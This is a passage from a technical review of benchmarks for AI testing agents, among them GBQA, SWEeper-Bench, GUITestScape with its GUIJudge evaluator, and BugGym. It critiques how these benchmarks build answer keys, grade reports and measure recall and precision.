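Gao and colleagues also describe three false reports. Two are the Zillow and UFC mistakes. In the third, the agent expected an article in the ESPN app and found only a video player. They count this as false because a video page need not contain an article. However, the player was showing the message "Unable to Play Video", which the agent also noted, so the page may have had a fault, unless a network problem caused the message. These cases are illustrations, so they can't show how often GUITester is right on released apps.

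### GBQA: an answer key made from one agent's reports

The games in GBQA are small web applications that agents play by sending commands to a server. One of them, CASTLE, is a text adventure with eight rooms in which the player collects three fragments of a key, combines them and unlocks the front door. GBQA lists three bugs in CASTLE: the player can assemble the key from only two fragments, the bedroom description mentions a small key hidden in a closed drawer, and dropped objects don't appear in the room description.

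If a testing agent found fewer bugs in a game than a set threshold, the generating system added features, interactions or story branches and tested the game again. The agent's 378 reports from this process became candidates for the answer key, and the three engineers accepted 124 of them. To be valid, a bug had to be reproducible, contradict the design specification or a player's clear expectation, and come from the game itself rather than from an unsupported command or a poor strategy. The engineers agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's $\alpha$ of 0.901, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

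Jiang and colleagues call the 124 bugs "injected" in their ICLR abstract, but the key comes from the testing agent's reports, not from a record of what the system injected. The key may therefore leave out the kinds of bugs the agent tends to miss. The loop that adds complexity makes this worse, because it keeps changing a game until this particular agent can find bugs in it. If the system kept a record of its injections, comparing it with the key would show how many the agent missed.

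Results from *PROBE*, the benchmark whose key consists of bugs that maintainers later fixed, suggest that such blind spots are common to many agents. *PROBE* ran GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, nine times on the same code. Another model found a listed bug only 5% of the time when all nine runs had missed it, but 87% of the time when all nine had found it. Within the same type of bug, Luna's runs also overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. A key assembled from one agent's findings would therefore contain too many bugs that other agents also find easily, which would inflate those agents' recall. The agents in *PROBE* mostly read source code instead of playing games, so the size of the effect may differ in GBQA.

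A language model grades each report by comparing it with every listed bug in the game. It considers the symptom, the expectation that the game violated, the conditions for reproducing the problem and the part of the game affected, and returns at most one match. Jiang and colleagues tried four models in this role and chose GPT-5.2, whose ratings correlated most strongly with human ratings (0.903). This correlation is reassuring, but it does not measure how often the model wrongly accepts or rejects a match.

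The best agent found 60 of the 124 bugs, or 48.39%. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, in reasoning mode, with 500 steps per game and access to the design documents and source code. Without the documents and code, it found 44 bugs. More steps helped most with bugs that require an agent to remember earlier events, and the share of these it found was still rising at nearly 500 steps.

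In a separate demonstration on CASTLE, one agent tested the game and another, Claude Code, repaired it. After three rounds they had found and fixed all three listed bugs, which Jiang and colleagues report as a discovery rate of 100%. This rate covers only the listed bugs, and CASTLE may have others that neither the testing agent nor the agent that produced the answer key noticed.

#### Is recall enough?

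GBQA publishes only recall because Jiang and colleagues expect reviewers to filter out false reports efficiently. Although they don't mention it, this choice also avoids penalizing agents for correctly reporting unlisted bugs. Such reports can't lower recall, but they do lower the precision score in GUITestBench.

Building GBQA's answer key was a small test of whether such filtering is efficient. The engineers rejected 254 of the 378 candidates, about two in three, but they had fewer than 13 to review per game, and their high agreement shows that they could tell which were valid. The argument that filtering is efficient is therefore reasonable at that scale.

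It is much weaker for larger software. Across the ten models in *PROBE*, recall rose mainly with the number of reports (correlation 0.94). Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 reached 15.9% recall with 8,372 reports, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 15.2% with 5,019. A ranking by recall would put Muse Spark ahead, but a reviewer would have to read about 3,350 more reports to find about 17 more listed bugs.

Most reports in *PROBE* described real bugs, although few matched the key. Precision against the key was at most 8.1%, but a panel of language models confirmed 84% of a sample of unmatched reports as real bugs. The researchers graded 180 of the sampled reports by hand and, excluding those that either side found inconclusive, agreed with the panel on 93%. The share of real reports was 64% to 73% for Muse Spark and two other models, and 89% to 95% for the rest. At the lower rates, about 2,300 to 3,000 of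 Muse Spark's reports would be false, but recall doesn't distinguish it from a model with few false reports.

A recall-only score also gives developers no reason to make an agent selective about what it reports. GBQA's baseline agent gives each anomaly a confidence score and reports only those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold could raise recall but never reduce it, because the agent would still report everything it did before. Publishing the number of reports next to recall would at least let readers see how much work each agent creates.

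The GBQA project has since begun to move from generated games to real software. The code repository of Jiang and colleagues now describes tasks built from GitHub releases, each with a stored file of known bugs. The file is likely less complete for such software than for a small game, because the software is larger and was not designed for the benchmark.

### SWEeper-Bench: one hidden bug per application

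*SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to fix the bugs they find. It has 200 tasks, each from a different open-source web application. For each application, the researchers found a change that had fixed a user-visible bug and took the version of the code just before it. They chose bugs that are hard to find but obvious once seen, and reproduced every one by hand in a browser.

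The agent receives the source code, a running copy of the application, a browser and a one-sentence request that names an area of the product, such as "Find and fix issues in Focalboard's board sharing and membership." It can't see the original bug report, the fix or the code's history. The benchmark evaluates only the agent's changes to the code, so an agent that notices the bug but can't fix it scores zero, the same as one that never notices it.

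Another agent, the verifier, then uses the repaired application through a browser without seeing the code. It follows two scripts, which Yao and colleagues call behaviour tests. The target test repeats the steps that used to expose the bug and checks that the application now behaves correctly. The preservation test checks that nearby features still work. The repair must pass both tests. Because the verifier looks only at what a user would see, it can accept a repair whose code differs completely from the original one.

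Yao and colleagues measured the verifier's accuracy by running both tests three times on the unrepaired version of every application and on the version with the original fix. An ideal verifier would fail every unrepaired version on the target test and pass everything else. The default verifier, which runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, wrongly passed 0.2% of the unrepaired versions on the target test and correctly passed 99.8% of the fixed ones. On the preservation test, it passed 99.2% of the unrepaired versions and 99.3% of the fixed ones. These results are excellent, but they cover only clear bugs and known good fixes. Agents also produce partial and unusual repairs, on which the verifier could make more mistakes.

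The best of 15 agents, xAI's Grok 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, passed 59.0% of the tasks, and nine agents passed fewer than half. Few failures came from the preservation test, which every agent passed at least 97.5% of the time. When Yao and colleagues gave five of the agents a description of the bug and the expected behaviour, the pass rates of those five rose from between 35.0% and 51.5% to between 96.0% and 96.5%. The agents could repair nearly all of these bugs but had trouble finding them.

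To see where the agents failed, Yao and colleagues divided each run into five stages. GPT-5.6 Luna read the trajectories and judged the first three stages, using a description written from the original fix. Behaviour tests determined the last two. The table shows the average for each stage over 14 agents and the share of runs that continued to the next stage, calculated from those averages.

| Stage | Share of all runs | Share of runs that had reached the previous stage |
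|---|---|---|
| Reached the feature with the bug | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Identified the faulty behaviour | 50.0% | 66% |
| Found the cause | 43.8% | 88% |
| Passed the target test | 41.0% | 94% |
| Also passed the preservation test | 40.8% | 99.5% |

Yao and colleagues call identifying the faulty behaviour the biggest bottleneck. Of all runs, 25.4% reached the feature but failed to identify the bug, only slightly more than the 24.6% that never reached the feature. The bottleneck is clearer among the runs that reached it, since a third of those failed to identify the bug.

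Some agents failed at this stage because they never performed the action that exposes the bug, and others because they saw the failure but did not recognise it. As an example of the first, in Answer, a question-and-answer application, Grok 4.6 accepted answers and withdrew its acceptance but never opened a question through its short link, where the fault was. A single identification score combines both kinds of failure, whereas Chen and colleagues count triggering a defect and detecting it separately.

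### What a single-target score leaves out

The task built on Focalboard, a tool for managing projects on shared boards, illustrates both the quality of the benchmark's bugs and the limits of its scoring. When one user shares a board with another, the application saves the new membership but doesn't add the board to the recipient's sidebar. Everything looks normal to the person who shared it, and the recipient can still open the board through a direct link. To see the problem, a tester has to create a board, share it, log out, log in as the recipient and look at the sidebar. The test takes nine steps, and the fix is a single function call.

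Yao and colleagues examined four agents on this task, and all four reached the sidebar with the missing board. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 recognised the bug and fixed it. Claude Opus 5 decided the behaviour was intended, because the application's existing unit tests expected no change to the sidebar. GPT-6 Astra moved on to other bugs without comment.

Opus and Astra both score zero. This is a fair description of Opus's run, because Opus saw the fault but trusted the wrong oracle. Astra missed the target, but it may have fixed several real bugs in board sharing or changed code that worked. The verifier doesn't check these other changes unless one breaks something in the preservation test. Two agents that fix the target also get the same score even if one repairs five other bugs and the other repairs none.

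The omission matters more because the instructions require every agent to keep exploring the area after the first issue it can fix. Astra did this, though incompletely. Yao and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a complete search of the area should include the target bug. That justifies marking the search as incomplete, but not as worthless. They acknowledge that the benchmark measures recall rather than precision and that fixes to other real bugs receive no credit.

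GPT-5.6 Luna changed a median of 49 lines of code per task when given the open-ended request, compared with 13 when given a description of the bug. The difference suggests how much work goes ungraded. Many of the additional lines may repair other bugs, but they could equally be unnecessary edits or failed attempts to fix the target bug.

*Active-SWE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) grades such work separately. In each of its 1,663 tasks, an agent reviews a set of files without a bug report. The closed-set part of the evaluation runs the tests that accompanied the original fixes. The other part covers bugs that nobody recorded. The agent has to write tests for the bugs that its changes are meant to fix, and a useful test must fail on the old code and pass on the new. A judge then matches each test to the bug it demonstrates. The agent succeeds only if every bug it claims to have fixed has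 at least one such test. Under this rule, Astra could have earned credit for its other repairs in Focalboard.

The rule is strict in that one unsupported claim cancels the credit for all the others in the same task, but it is lenient about evidence. A test that fails before a change and passes after it proves only that the change altered the program's behaviour, not that the old behaviour was wrong. The agent writes both the repair and the test, so it can build the same mistake into both. Opus's error shows that even the developers' own tests can contain a mistaken expectation.

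### The case for fixed lists

One good reason to use closed-set evaluation in these benchmarks is cost. Verifying a SWEeper-Bench task costs about $0.16, or $32 for all 200 tasks. Matching text is cheaper still. *PROBE* compares 1,000 reports with its key for $5 to $8, less than a cent per report, whereas the Veritas system spent $1.79 on average to confirm or reject a single candidate vulnerability. The two tasks are very different, but deciding whether a report matches a known bug will usually take less work than deciding whether an unknown bug is real.

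The scores are also repeatable. In three runs of SWEeper-Bench's verifiers on the same versions, pass rates had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. In each of five runs, the matcher in *PROBE* found 65 or 66 of 67 known matches and accepted at most one wrong pair. Jiang and colleagues argue that published lists also let other researchers compare results. Earlier game-testing agents ran in proprietary environments, without a list of bugs that outsiders could check.

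The most useful property of a closed set is probably its fixed denominator. Every agent on SWEeper-Bench looks for the same 200 bugs, all known to exist, so a missed bug is the agent's failure. In open-set evaluation, an agent that finds nothing may have searched badly or been given software with few bugs.

A known target also makes controlled experiments possible. Yao and colleagues could describe the bug to an agent only because they already knew what it was. In another experiment, they removed the instruction to test in the browser. Without it, GPT-5.6 Luna used the browser in only two of the 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 in six. Luna's pass rate fell from 42.0% to 39.5% and GLM's from 43.5% to 31.5%. Because the tasks and grading stayed the same, these drops reflect the effect of removing the instruction, apart from random variation between runs.

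The size of the bug list limits how precisely a benchmark can compare agents. With 200 tasks, a pass rate of 59.0% has a 95% margin of error of about seven points, so the top five agents on SWEeper-Bench, which passed between 56.5% and 59.0%, are effectively tied. GUITestBench's 143 tasks share 26 defects, so its results are less precise than those from 143 independent tasks would be. An agent that learns to recognise one more defect could gain credit in five or six tasks, raising its recall by about four points.

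## GUITestScape: judging reports against correctness criteria

GUITestScape, a benchmark of Android apps by Chen and colleagues, grades agents against descriptions of how an app should behave rather than a list of its known failures. An evaluator called GUIJudge decides whether an agent found a violation. Several of the researchers also worked on the benchmark's predecessor, GUITestBench. GUITestScape has about 20 times as many known defects and no longer ties each task to a single defect.

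### Two complaints about closed-set evaluation

Chen and colleagues argue that closed-set evaluation can't handle a defect that nobody annotated, because the grader has nothing to check the report against. They also object that such benchmarks usually reduce a whole run to one final verdict. A run scores zero whether the agent never reaches the screen with the defect, reaches it but doesn't perform the action that exposes the defect, or exposes the defect but fails to recognise it. However, a developer would have to fix the agent's navigation in the first case and its judgement in the last.

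Scoring a run in stages and grading unlisted defects are separate problems. SWEeper-Bench divides runs into stages although its answer key has only one bug per application, and an open-set benchmark could give each run a single verdict. GUIJudge's stage-by-stage scores are useful for diagnosis, but they don't show that it can grade unlisted defects.

Chen and colleagues also criticise earlier benchmarks for testing almost only interaction defects, where the app responds wrongly to a user's action. They add display defects, which are faults in how a screen looks. A single screenshot can be enough to reveal a display defect, but detecting an interaction defect requires comparing the action with the screens before and after it. The benchmark divides the two types into five fault modes.

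| Fault mode | Type | Example from GUITestScape |
|---|---|---|
| Content rendering | Display | In a recipe app, one of three options in a dialog appears as a row of garbled squares. |
| Element layout | Display | In a music app's settings, two icons are noticeably larger than the others, so the text beside them is out of line. |
| Operation no response | Interaction | In a task manager, searching for "Exercise" leaves the full, unfiltered list on the screen. |
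| Navigation logic error | Interaction | In a picture-sharing app, closing the list of reasons for reporting a picture sends the user to the home feed instead of back to the picture. |
| Unexpected task result | Interaction | In a stock-market app, switching the language to Chinese leaves the news in English. |

### The benchmark and its test basis

GUITestScape covers 61 real apps and 508 "preset" defects, which Chen and colleagues collected from public issue trackers and bug reports. About half are display defects. The 508 defects form a conventional answer key because the researchers knew about each one before any agent ran.

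GUITestScape groups the defects into 82 scenarios. Each scenario specifies the app's data and the phone's settings, which the benchmark restores before every run. Otherwise, a defect could disappear for reasons unrelated to the agent. For example, the search fault in the task manager is invisible if the list is empty. Each scenario contains about six preset defects on average, so an agent can encounter several in one run.

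The scenarios yield 384 navigation tasks, which lead to the relevant part of the app from different starting points and with varying amounts of guidance. No task mentions the defect or the expected behaviour. In the picture-sharing app, one task asks the agent to check whether the reporting page has an option for Japanese law and then to close the page with the "X" in the corner, which is the faulty button. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark therefore tests how agents carry out a given task, not whether they can decide what to test.

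Each scenario also has a test basis. Testers use this term for whatever knowledge they derive their tests from. According to the standard definitions in imbus' *test basis*, a glossary entry from a software-testing company, it may be a document such as a requirements specification, but it may also be an undocumented understanding of how the software should behave. A human tester can work from such an understanding. An automated judge needs it in writing, so Chen and colleagues wrote it down as a set of correctness criteria, each with three parts:

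- a precondition, which is the state the app has to be in,
- the interaction or event after which the expected behaviour should occur,
- the observable evidence that shows whether it did.

A criterion describes correct behaviour without specifying how the app might violate it or which route the agent takes. GUITester found that closing a dialog in Pinterest also closed the menu behind it, and a screenshot can't show whether this was a bug or a design choice. A criterion stating which screen should remain would settle the question, if whoever wrote it knew what the designers intended.

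### How GUIJudge grades a run

GUIJudge receives the trajectory, the agent's report, the task and the test basis. It returns separate verdicts for three stages, called Reach, Trigger and Detect.

GUIJudge starts by choosing the criterion that applies and searching the trajectory for the part where that criterion matters. A language model first looks for a step that matches the precondition. If there is none, the run fails at Reach. After a match, the model looks for a later step that matches the description of the evidence, and GUIJudge saves everything from the first step to the second as a segment. It repeats this until the trajectory ends. The matching is deliberately loose, so a page of the right type with the right main controls is enough, even if the scroll position or language differs.

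Two verifiers then examine the saved segments. The display verifier checks each screen separately, using a text summary of the page's structure alongside the screen itself. It is instructed to report only visible anomalies whose location it can specify. The interaction verifier goes through the actions one at a time, using screenshots from before and after each to decide whether the app responded incorrectly. It must not count the agent's own mistakes, such as a missed tap or a skipped step, as defects. It also must not speculate about anything the screenshots and the record of the run don't show, such as a network failure.

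If the interaction verifier finds a defect, the run passes Trigger. Display defects have no separate Trigger stage because they are visible as soon as the screen appears. Finally, GUIJudge compares the verified defect with the agent's report, and the run passes Detect if the two are consistent.

The stock-market app shows how the stages work together. The task is to switch the News tab to Chinese. After the agent selects "Chinese (Simplified)", the language button changes from "EN" to "ZH", but the headlines, article text and navigation tabs stay in English. A suitable criterion might use the open News tab as the precondition, selecting Chinese as the interaction, and a page in Chinese as the evidence. The interaction verifier confirmed that the agent had selected the right option and concluded that the app had recorded the preference without applying it to the content.

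The untranslated tabs are stronger evidence of a bug than the headlines, because a news app might carry stories from English-language publishers regardless of the user's language setting. With only the headlines, a judge would need the criterion to know that the stories should change language too.

The table shows how GUIJudge's rules would apply to five invented runs of this task.

| What the agent does | Reach | Trigger | Detect |
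|---|---|---|---|
| Never finds the News tab | No | No | No |
| Opens the News tab but never selects Chinese | Yes | No | No |
| Selects Chinese and declares the task complete | Yes | Yes | No |
| Selects Chinese and reports that the page is still in English | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selects Chinese and reports only that a share price is out of date | Yes | Yes | No |

An end-state grader would give four of these runs a zero. The third agent probably saw "ZH" on the button and assumed the switch had worked. The last one may have found a real defect, but its report doesn't match the one GUIJudge verified.

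### Agreement with human labels

To validate GUIJudge, Chen and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on a set of trajectories. GUIJudge's recall is the share of the agents' correct detections that it credited. At the Detect stage, recall was 97.12% and F1 was 93.95%. At both earlier stages, recall was 100%, with an F1 of 97.87% for Reach and 97.12% for Trigger.

The published recall and F1 imply a precision of about 91% at the Detect stage. They also match one set of whole-number counts for each fault mode, which add up to 104 correct detections. GUIJudge credited 101 of these and missed three. It also credited ten runs that it should have failed. Because the sample is small, the 95% Wilson intervals are wide, at about 92% to 99% for recall and 84% to 95% for precision.

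Eight of the ten undeserved credits concern display defects, so precision is about 85% for display defects and 97% for interaction defects. One possible reason is that the display verifier is told to count clipped or truncated text as a defect if the text is left incomplete, although many apps shorten long titles on purpose. Of the three detections that GUIJudge missed, two were unexpected task results and one was a layout fault.

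The table compares GUIJudge with two reduced versions of itself and five other evaluators. Precision is calculated from the published recall and F1.

| Evaluator | Recall | F1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUIJudge | 97.1% | 94.0% | 91% |
| GUIJudge without the search for relevant segments | 76.9% | 74.2% | 72% |
| GUIJudge with one verifier for all defects | 80.8% | 87.1% | 94% |
| GUITester's evaluator (interaction defects only) | 73.2% | 81.2% | 91% |
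| Rule-based evaluator (interaction defects only) | 69.6% | 80.4% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 67.3% | 67.5% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.3% | 64.1% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.9% | 61.9% | 73% |

Gao and colleagues built GUITester's evaluator for GUITestBench, combining rules with a model judge. It was the strongest evaluator after GUIJudge, which Chen and colleagues report beats it by 24 points of recall and 13 of F1. This comparison is uneven because GUITester's evaluator can't grade display defects, and its overall figures leave them out. On interaction defects alone, GUIJudge scores about 96.6% on both recall and F1, and it still leads by 23 points of recall and 15 of F1.

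The older evaluator rarely credits an incorrect detection, but it missed more than a quarter of the correct ones. If it missed a similar share on GUITestBench, the agents there found more defects than their scores indicate.

The three language models did worst on layout faults, where Claude Opus 4.6 credited only 15% of the correct detections and GPT-5.4 only 24%. They had to judge long trajectories all at once. GUIJudge lost 20 points of recall when its segment search was removed, which suggests that this was a large part of their difficulty. The loss was smallest for buttons and searches that do nothing, since a single action reveals the fault. It was largest for unexpected task results, which a judge can often confirm only by comparing screens that are several steps apart.

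Using separate verifiers for the two types of defect reduces missed detections but increases undeserved credits. When Chen and colleagues replaced them with a single verifier, missed detections rose from three to 20, while undeserved credits fell from ten to five. Separate verifiers are a good trade-off when the labelled cases contain many real detections. They would be a worse one for an agent that files mostly false reports, because the judge would have many more chances to credit a false report.

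### What the agents found

Chen and colleagues then used GUIJudge to grade general-purpose models, small models trained to operate graphical interfaces, and coding agents. They report that the best model's recall at the Detect stage was 57.02%. Most of the models could reach the defects but did not recognise them. The table shows results for five models with one attempt per task. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the share of exposed defects that the model reported. A display defect counts as triggered here once the agent has reached it.

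| Model | Reach | Trigger | Detect | Detected, as a share of triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.8 | 88.4% | 80.3% | 40.6% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | 66.1% | 36.4% | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 79.1% | 68.3% | 23.2% | 34% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 68.1% | 54.9% | 7.5% | 14% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 70.1% | 59.5% | 4.1% | 7% |

Seed-1.8, a model from ByteDance, would rank above Gemini 3.1 Pro on a single score. Scoring the stages separately shows that Seed leads because it exposes more defects, although Gemini is slightly more likely to report a defect once it is on the screen. MAI-UI-8B, a small model trained to operate interfaces, exposed nearly as many defects as Gemini but reported very few of them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards following the user's request, which leads a model to continue with the task despite an anomaly.

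Detection rates also vary by type of defect. Seed detected 53% of the content-rendering faults but only 28% of the unexpected task results. Garbled text is wrong in any app, but to notice that a setting has had no effect, an agent has to remember what it asked for and check the outcome later. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best existing agent on GUITestBench, detected 30% of the navigation errors but only 5% of the content-rendering faults and 2% of the layout faults. GUITestBench has no display defects, so it couldn't have revealed this weakness.

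Chen and colleagues also gave each model three attempts. Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 then had the highest recall at the Detect stage, 72.5%, followed by OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra at about 70%. Claude Code triggered about 90% of the defects, so it was still weaker at recognizing defects than at triggering them.

The three-attempt ranking is unreliable, however, because the figures don't all seem to have the same denominator. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro is listed as detecting 73.6% of the unexpected task results but triggering only 50.0% of them, which is impossible if both are shares of all preset defects. For some models, the Detect figures look more like shares of the defects the model had already triggered. The table's single-attempt results don't have this problem. Seed's 40.55% corresponds to 206 of the 508 defects.

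### Giving the verifiers to the agents

If agents mainly fail to recognise defects, a separate program to recognise them should help. Chen and colleagues added GUIJudge's verifiers to three models without retraining them and left the navigation to the models.

| Model | Recall alone | Recall with verifiers | F1 alone | F1 with verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.5% | 57.0% | 11.7% | 69.1% |
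| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.4% | 61.3% | 46.2% | 71.1% |
| Seed-1.8 | 40.6% | 71.0% | 51.1% | 79.5% |

People graded the assisted agents because GUIJudge would otherwise have been grading the output of its own verifiers. Precision, calculated as before, rose from about 26% to 88% for UI-TARS and from 69% to 90% for Seed, so the gains did not come from reporting more freely.

UI-TARS's result needs some caution. Its assisted recall, 57.02%, is the same figure that Chen and colleagues give for the best model in the main comparison. It is also slightly higher than the 54.9% of defects that UI-TARS triggered on its own, although the verifiers should not affect how it navigates. Random variation between runs or differences between GUIJudge and the human graders could account for this two-point gap, but the improvement in recall is far too large for either to explain.

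It is less clear how much of the gain an ordinary tester could expect. In the published algorithm, the interaction verifier uses the test basis. If the assisted agents also had the test basis, they knew more about the intended behaviour than the unassisted ones did. A team testing its own app could supply the same information, but someone would have to write it first.

### How open is the evaluation?

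GUITestScape can, in principle, credit some defects that its answer key lacks. Let $D$ be the set of preset defects, $B$ the set of criteria, and $V(b)$ all the ways in which the app could violate a criterion $b$. A matcher with only the answer key can credit reports of defects in $D$. A judge that applies the criteria can credit any defect in

$$\bigcup_{b \in B} V(b)$$

which should contain $D$ and may contain much more. In the stock-market app, the preset defect is that the page stays in English. Suppose that another version of the app switched to Japanese instead, or crashed when the user selected Chinese. A matcher would find no such entry on the key, but both faults violate the criterion that the page should appear in Chinese, so GUIJudge could credit them.

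GUIJudge can recognize new violations, but only of expectations that somebody wrote down as criteria. In the invented example, the out-of-date share price may be a worse fault than the untranslated page, but a criterion about languages does not cover it.

How much this excludes depends on what the criteria cover. Chen and colleagues wrote them from the developers' material on each app. The test basis sets out the app's design specifications and business logic and lists no defects. But each test basis belongs to one scenario, and the researchers built the scenarios around the preset defects, so the criteria probably cover mainly the features in which people had already found bugs. A feature with no reported bugs may have no criteria, and an answer key is most likely to miss bugs in such features.

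Chen and colleagues suggest that future work could extract criteria automatically from application documents, past interactions and the normal appearance of pages. They say their method already takes much less effort to construct than closed-set evaluation, but writing the test basis still takes some human effort. Covering a whole app, instead of only the parts with known bugs, would take more.

It is also unclear how much the verifiers use the criteria. Chen and colleagues write that both verifiers judge the segments under the selected criterion, but their published prompts list no criterion among the inputs. The display verifier gets a screenshot and the page summary, and the interaction verifier gets the tasks, the history and the current step with its two screenshots. If these inputs are complete, the criteria only determine which part of the trajectory the verifiers see, and the verdict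 is reference-free.

That would make GUIJudge more open in one respect, because the display verifier could confirm any broken icon in a saved segment, even if no criterion mentioned it. But verification would then depend on guesses about what each app's designers intended, which the test basis was supposed to make unnecessary. An agent might also get credit for finding the preset defect when the verifiers had confirmed only an unrelated fault, unless a further check prevented this.

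Recall is the share of the 508 preset defects that an agent finds, so finding unlisted defects does not raise it. Crediting reports of unlisted defects would, at best, stop them from lowering the agent's precision. A separate count of confirmed unlisted defects would show what the open part of the evaluation contributes.

The validation has the same gap, since Chen and colleagues report no results for unlisted anomalies. They compared GUIJudge with the human labels, the other evaluators and the two reduced versions, and tested how its performance changes with a different underlying model or with evidence removed. The 97.12% therefore measures how well GUIJudge recognises that an agent has found a defect the researchers already knew about. Its accuracy on defects nobody expected could be much lower.

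The existing data would allow a fairer test. The researchers could withhold some of the bug reports, have people who have not seen them write criteria for those entire apps, and check whether GUIJudge still credits agents that find the withheld bugs. Some image-recognition experiments similarly withhold classes during training. The test would also need mistaken reports about behaviour outside the criteria, such as GUITester's complaint that "UFC" led to a page about mixed martial arts. Without them, a judge that accepts every unfamiliar report would get a perfect score.

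## BugGym: planted bugs plus credit for confirmed extra ones

Riot Games published the BugGym benchmark in November 2026, and Ayush Maniar and Eryk Banatt describe it in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*. They planted bugs in a video game and graded agents against a list of them, but also gave credit for any other bug an agent reported if a judge confirmed it. Unlike GUITestScape's published results, BugGym's show how many unlisted bugs each of the four tested models found.

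### The game and its planted bugs

BugGym uses Dogwood, a single-player 3D role-playing game in which the player explores a world, talks to characters and carries out quests, such as fetching an item or defeating an enemy. Dogwood is an unpublished research game, so no model could have been trained on a walkthrough. BugGym has 48 families of quests. Each family has one variant with a planted bug and one without, which makes 96 trials per model.

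Maniar and Banatt call the variants without a planted bug "clean", but these may still contain bugs the developers introduced by accident. In ordinary playthroughs of Dogwood, outside BugGym, the agent often got stuck where the game's map of walkable ground was faulty, once between a cart and a large rock. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025), the study BugGym is modelled on, also reports four previously unknown bugs in online role-playing games, including a quest that required the player to kill six enemies but ended after five.

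The planted bugs fall into seven types:

- **Cross-quest interference:** two quests cause problems when the player pursues both at once.
- **Irreversible player actions:** the game allows an action that makes it crash or leaves the player stuck, such as destroying an item that a quest needs.
- **Entity placement:** something the quest needs is missing from the world or out of reach.
- **Wrong directions:** the instructions don't match the actual task.
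- **Balance concerns:** the player can finish the quest, but only by tedious means. For example, an enemy drops a key item 0.5% of the time instead of 50%.
- **Visual immersion breaks:** an object floats in the air, or a character is of the wrong kind.
- **Too much information:** the game reveals something too early, such as a twist in the story.

Maniar and Banatt also divide the planted bugs into 37 functional bugs, which break the game's mechanics or the player's progress, and 11 design concerns about communication, balance or presentation.

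The agent learns only which character gives the quest and where to start. It acts through commands such as "talk to this character" and gets back mostly structured data, though it can also take screenshots. When something seems wrong, it files a report stating what it expected, what it observed and whether the problem blocks further play. The system adds the player's position, the state of the quest and the latest screenshot to the report. A trial ends when the agent has completed every assigned quest, marks a problem as blocking or runs out of time.

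### How the judge sorts the reports

The judge is GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model that is also one of the four being tested. It uses the answer key, the source code and the trajectory, but it can't play the game. The table shows how its four verdicts affect the scores.

| Verdict | When it applies | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | The report matches a planted bug, and the run contains evidence of the problem. | Raises precision and can raise recall |
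| Unintended | The report matches no planted bug, but the judge confirms a real one. | Raises precision and can raise the count of extras |
| False | The evidence contradicts the report. | Lowers precision and raises the false discovery rate |
| Inconclusive | The evidence doesn't settle the question. | Lowers precision only |

Because credit requires evidence from the run, an agent can't earn it by guessing a bug that happens to be on the key. The judge also gives no credit for bugs it finds itself while reading the code.

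BugGym treats reports about failures of the agent's own tools as out of scope and removes them before calculating precision. The WebProber study counted such reports as false, and they made up most of the errors. BugGym's precision figures would probably be lower if it did the same.

### Precision, false discoveries, recall and extras

BugGym merges duplicates within each trial before it counts an agent's reports. In the letters of the earlier algebra, the judge accepts $m$ of the $n$ in-scope reports as planted bugs and $u$ as unintended ones, and rejects $f$ as false. The rest are inconclusive. The $m$ reports cover $d$ distinct bugs out of the $B$ that were planted, and the $u$ reports cover $e$ distinct unintended ones. BugGym then has four metrics:

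$$P_{\text{aug}} = \frac{m+u}{n}, \quad \text{FDR} = \frac{f}{n}, \quad R_{\text{planted}} = \frac{d}{B}, \quad \text{Extras} = e$$

Augmented precision ($P_{\text{aug}}$) and the false discovery rate (FDR) count reports, while planted-bug recall and extras count distinct bugs. The FDR differs from the more familiar false-positive rate, which would require counting the cases where there was no bug and the agent correctly reported none. The clean variants can't provide that count because they may contain bugs of their own.

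Recall excludes extras because nobody knows how many unintended bugs the game contains. Adding extras only to the numerator could push recall above 100%. Adding them to the denominator as well would make each model's recall depend on what the other models found. For example, GPT-6 Astra found 31 planted bugs and 11 extras. The four models' extras add up to 34, but some may be duplicates, so the number of known unintended bugs is between 11 and 34. Astra's recall of all known bugs would therefore be between 51% and 71%, and its recall of all bugs would be lower if there are unintended bugs that no model found.

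### Bug Hunt Bench

BugGym's judge checks whether an unmatched report describes a real bug, an idea that comes from *Bug Hunt Bench*, Pawel Huryn's benchmark for coding agents. Huryn put 105 bugs into two production codebases, a code editor extension and a learning platform. Most are old bugs that Huryn restored by undoing the developers' fixes. The codebases' own tests still pass, so agents can't use them to locate the bugs. Each agent tries to find and fix the bugs, and a judge compares its code changes with a withheld answer key without knowing which model made them.

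Huryn counts repairs of real bugs beyond the planted ones but leaves them out of the score. The supply of such bugs has no known limit, so Huryn argues that crediting them would reward volume. Over three runs at its highest effort setting, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 fixed an average of 51.3 planted bugs and 26.3 others.

BugGym gives extras more weight, because they count towards precision. This protects an agent that reports real but unlisted bugs, but the problem that worries Huryn can still arise to some degree. An agent with ten correct reports and five false ones has a precision of 67%. If it adds 15 reports of real but trivial bugs, its precision rises to 83%, although it still has five false reports and its planted-bug recall is unchanged.

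### The four models' results

The table gives the published results, with the number of planted bugs calculated from recall. Luna, Sol and Astra are OpenAI models, and Argon is Google's.

| Model | Reports | Planted bugs found | Planted-bug recall | Augmented precision | False discovery rate | Extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 31 of 48 | 64.6% | 98.5% | 0.0% | 11 |
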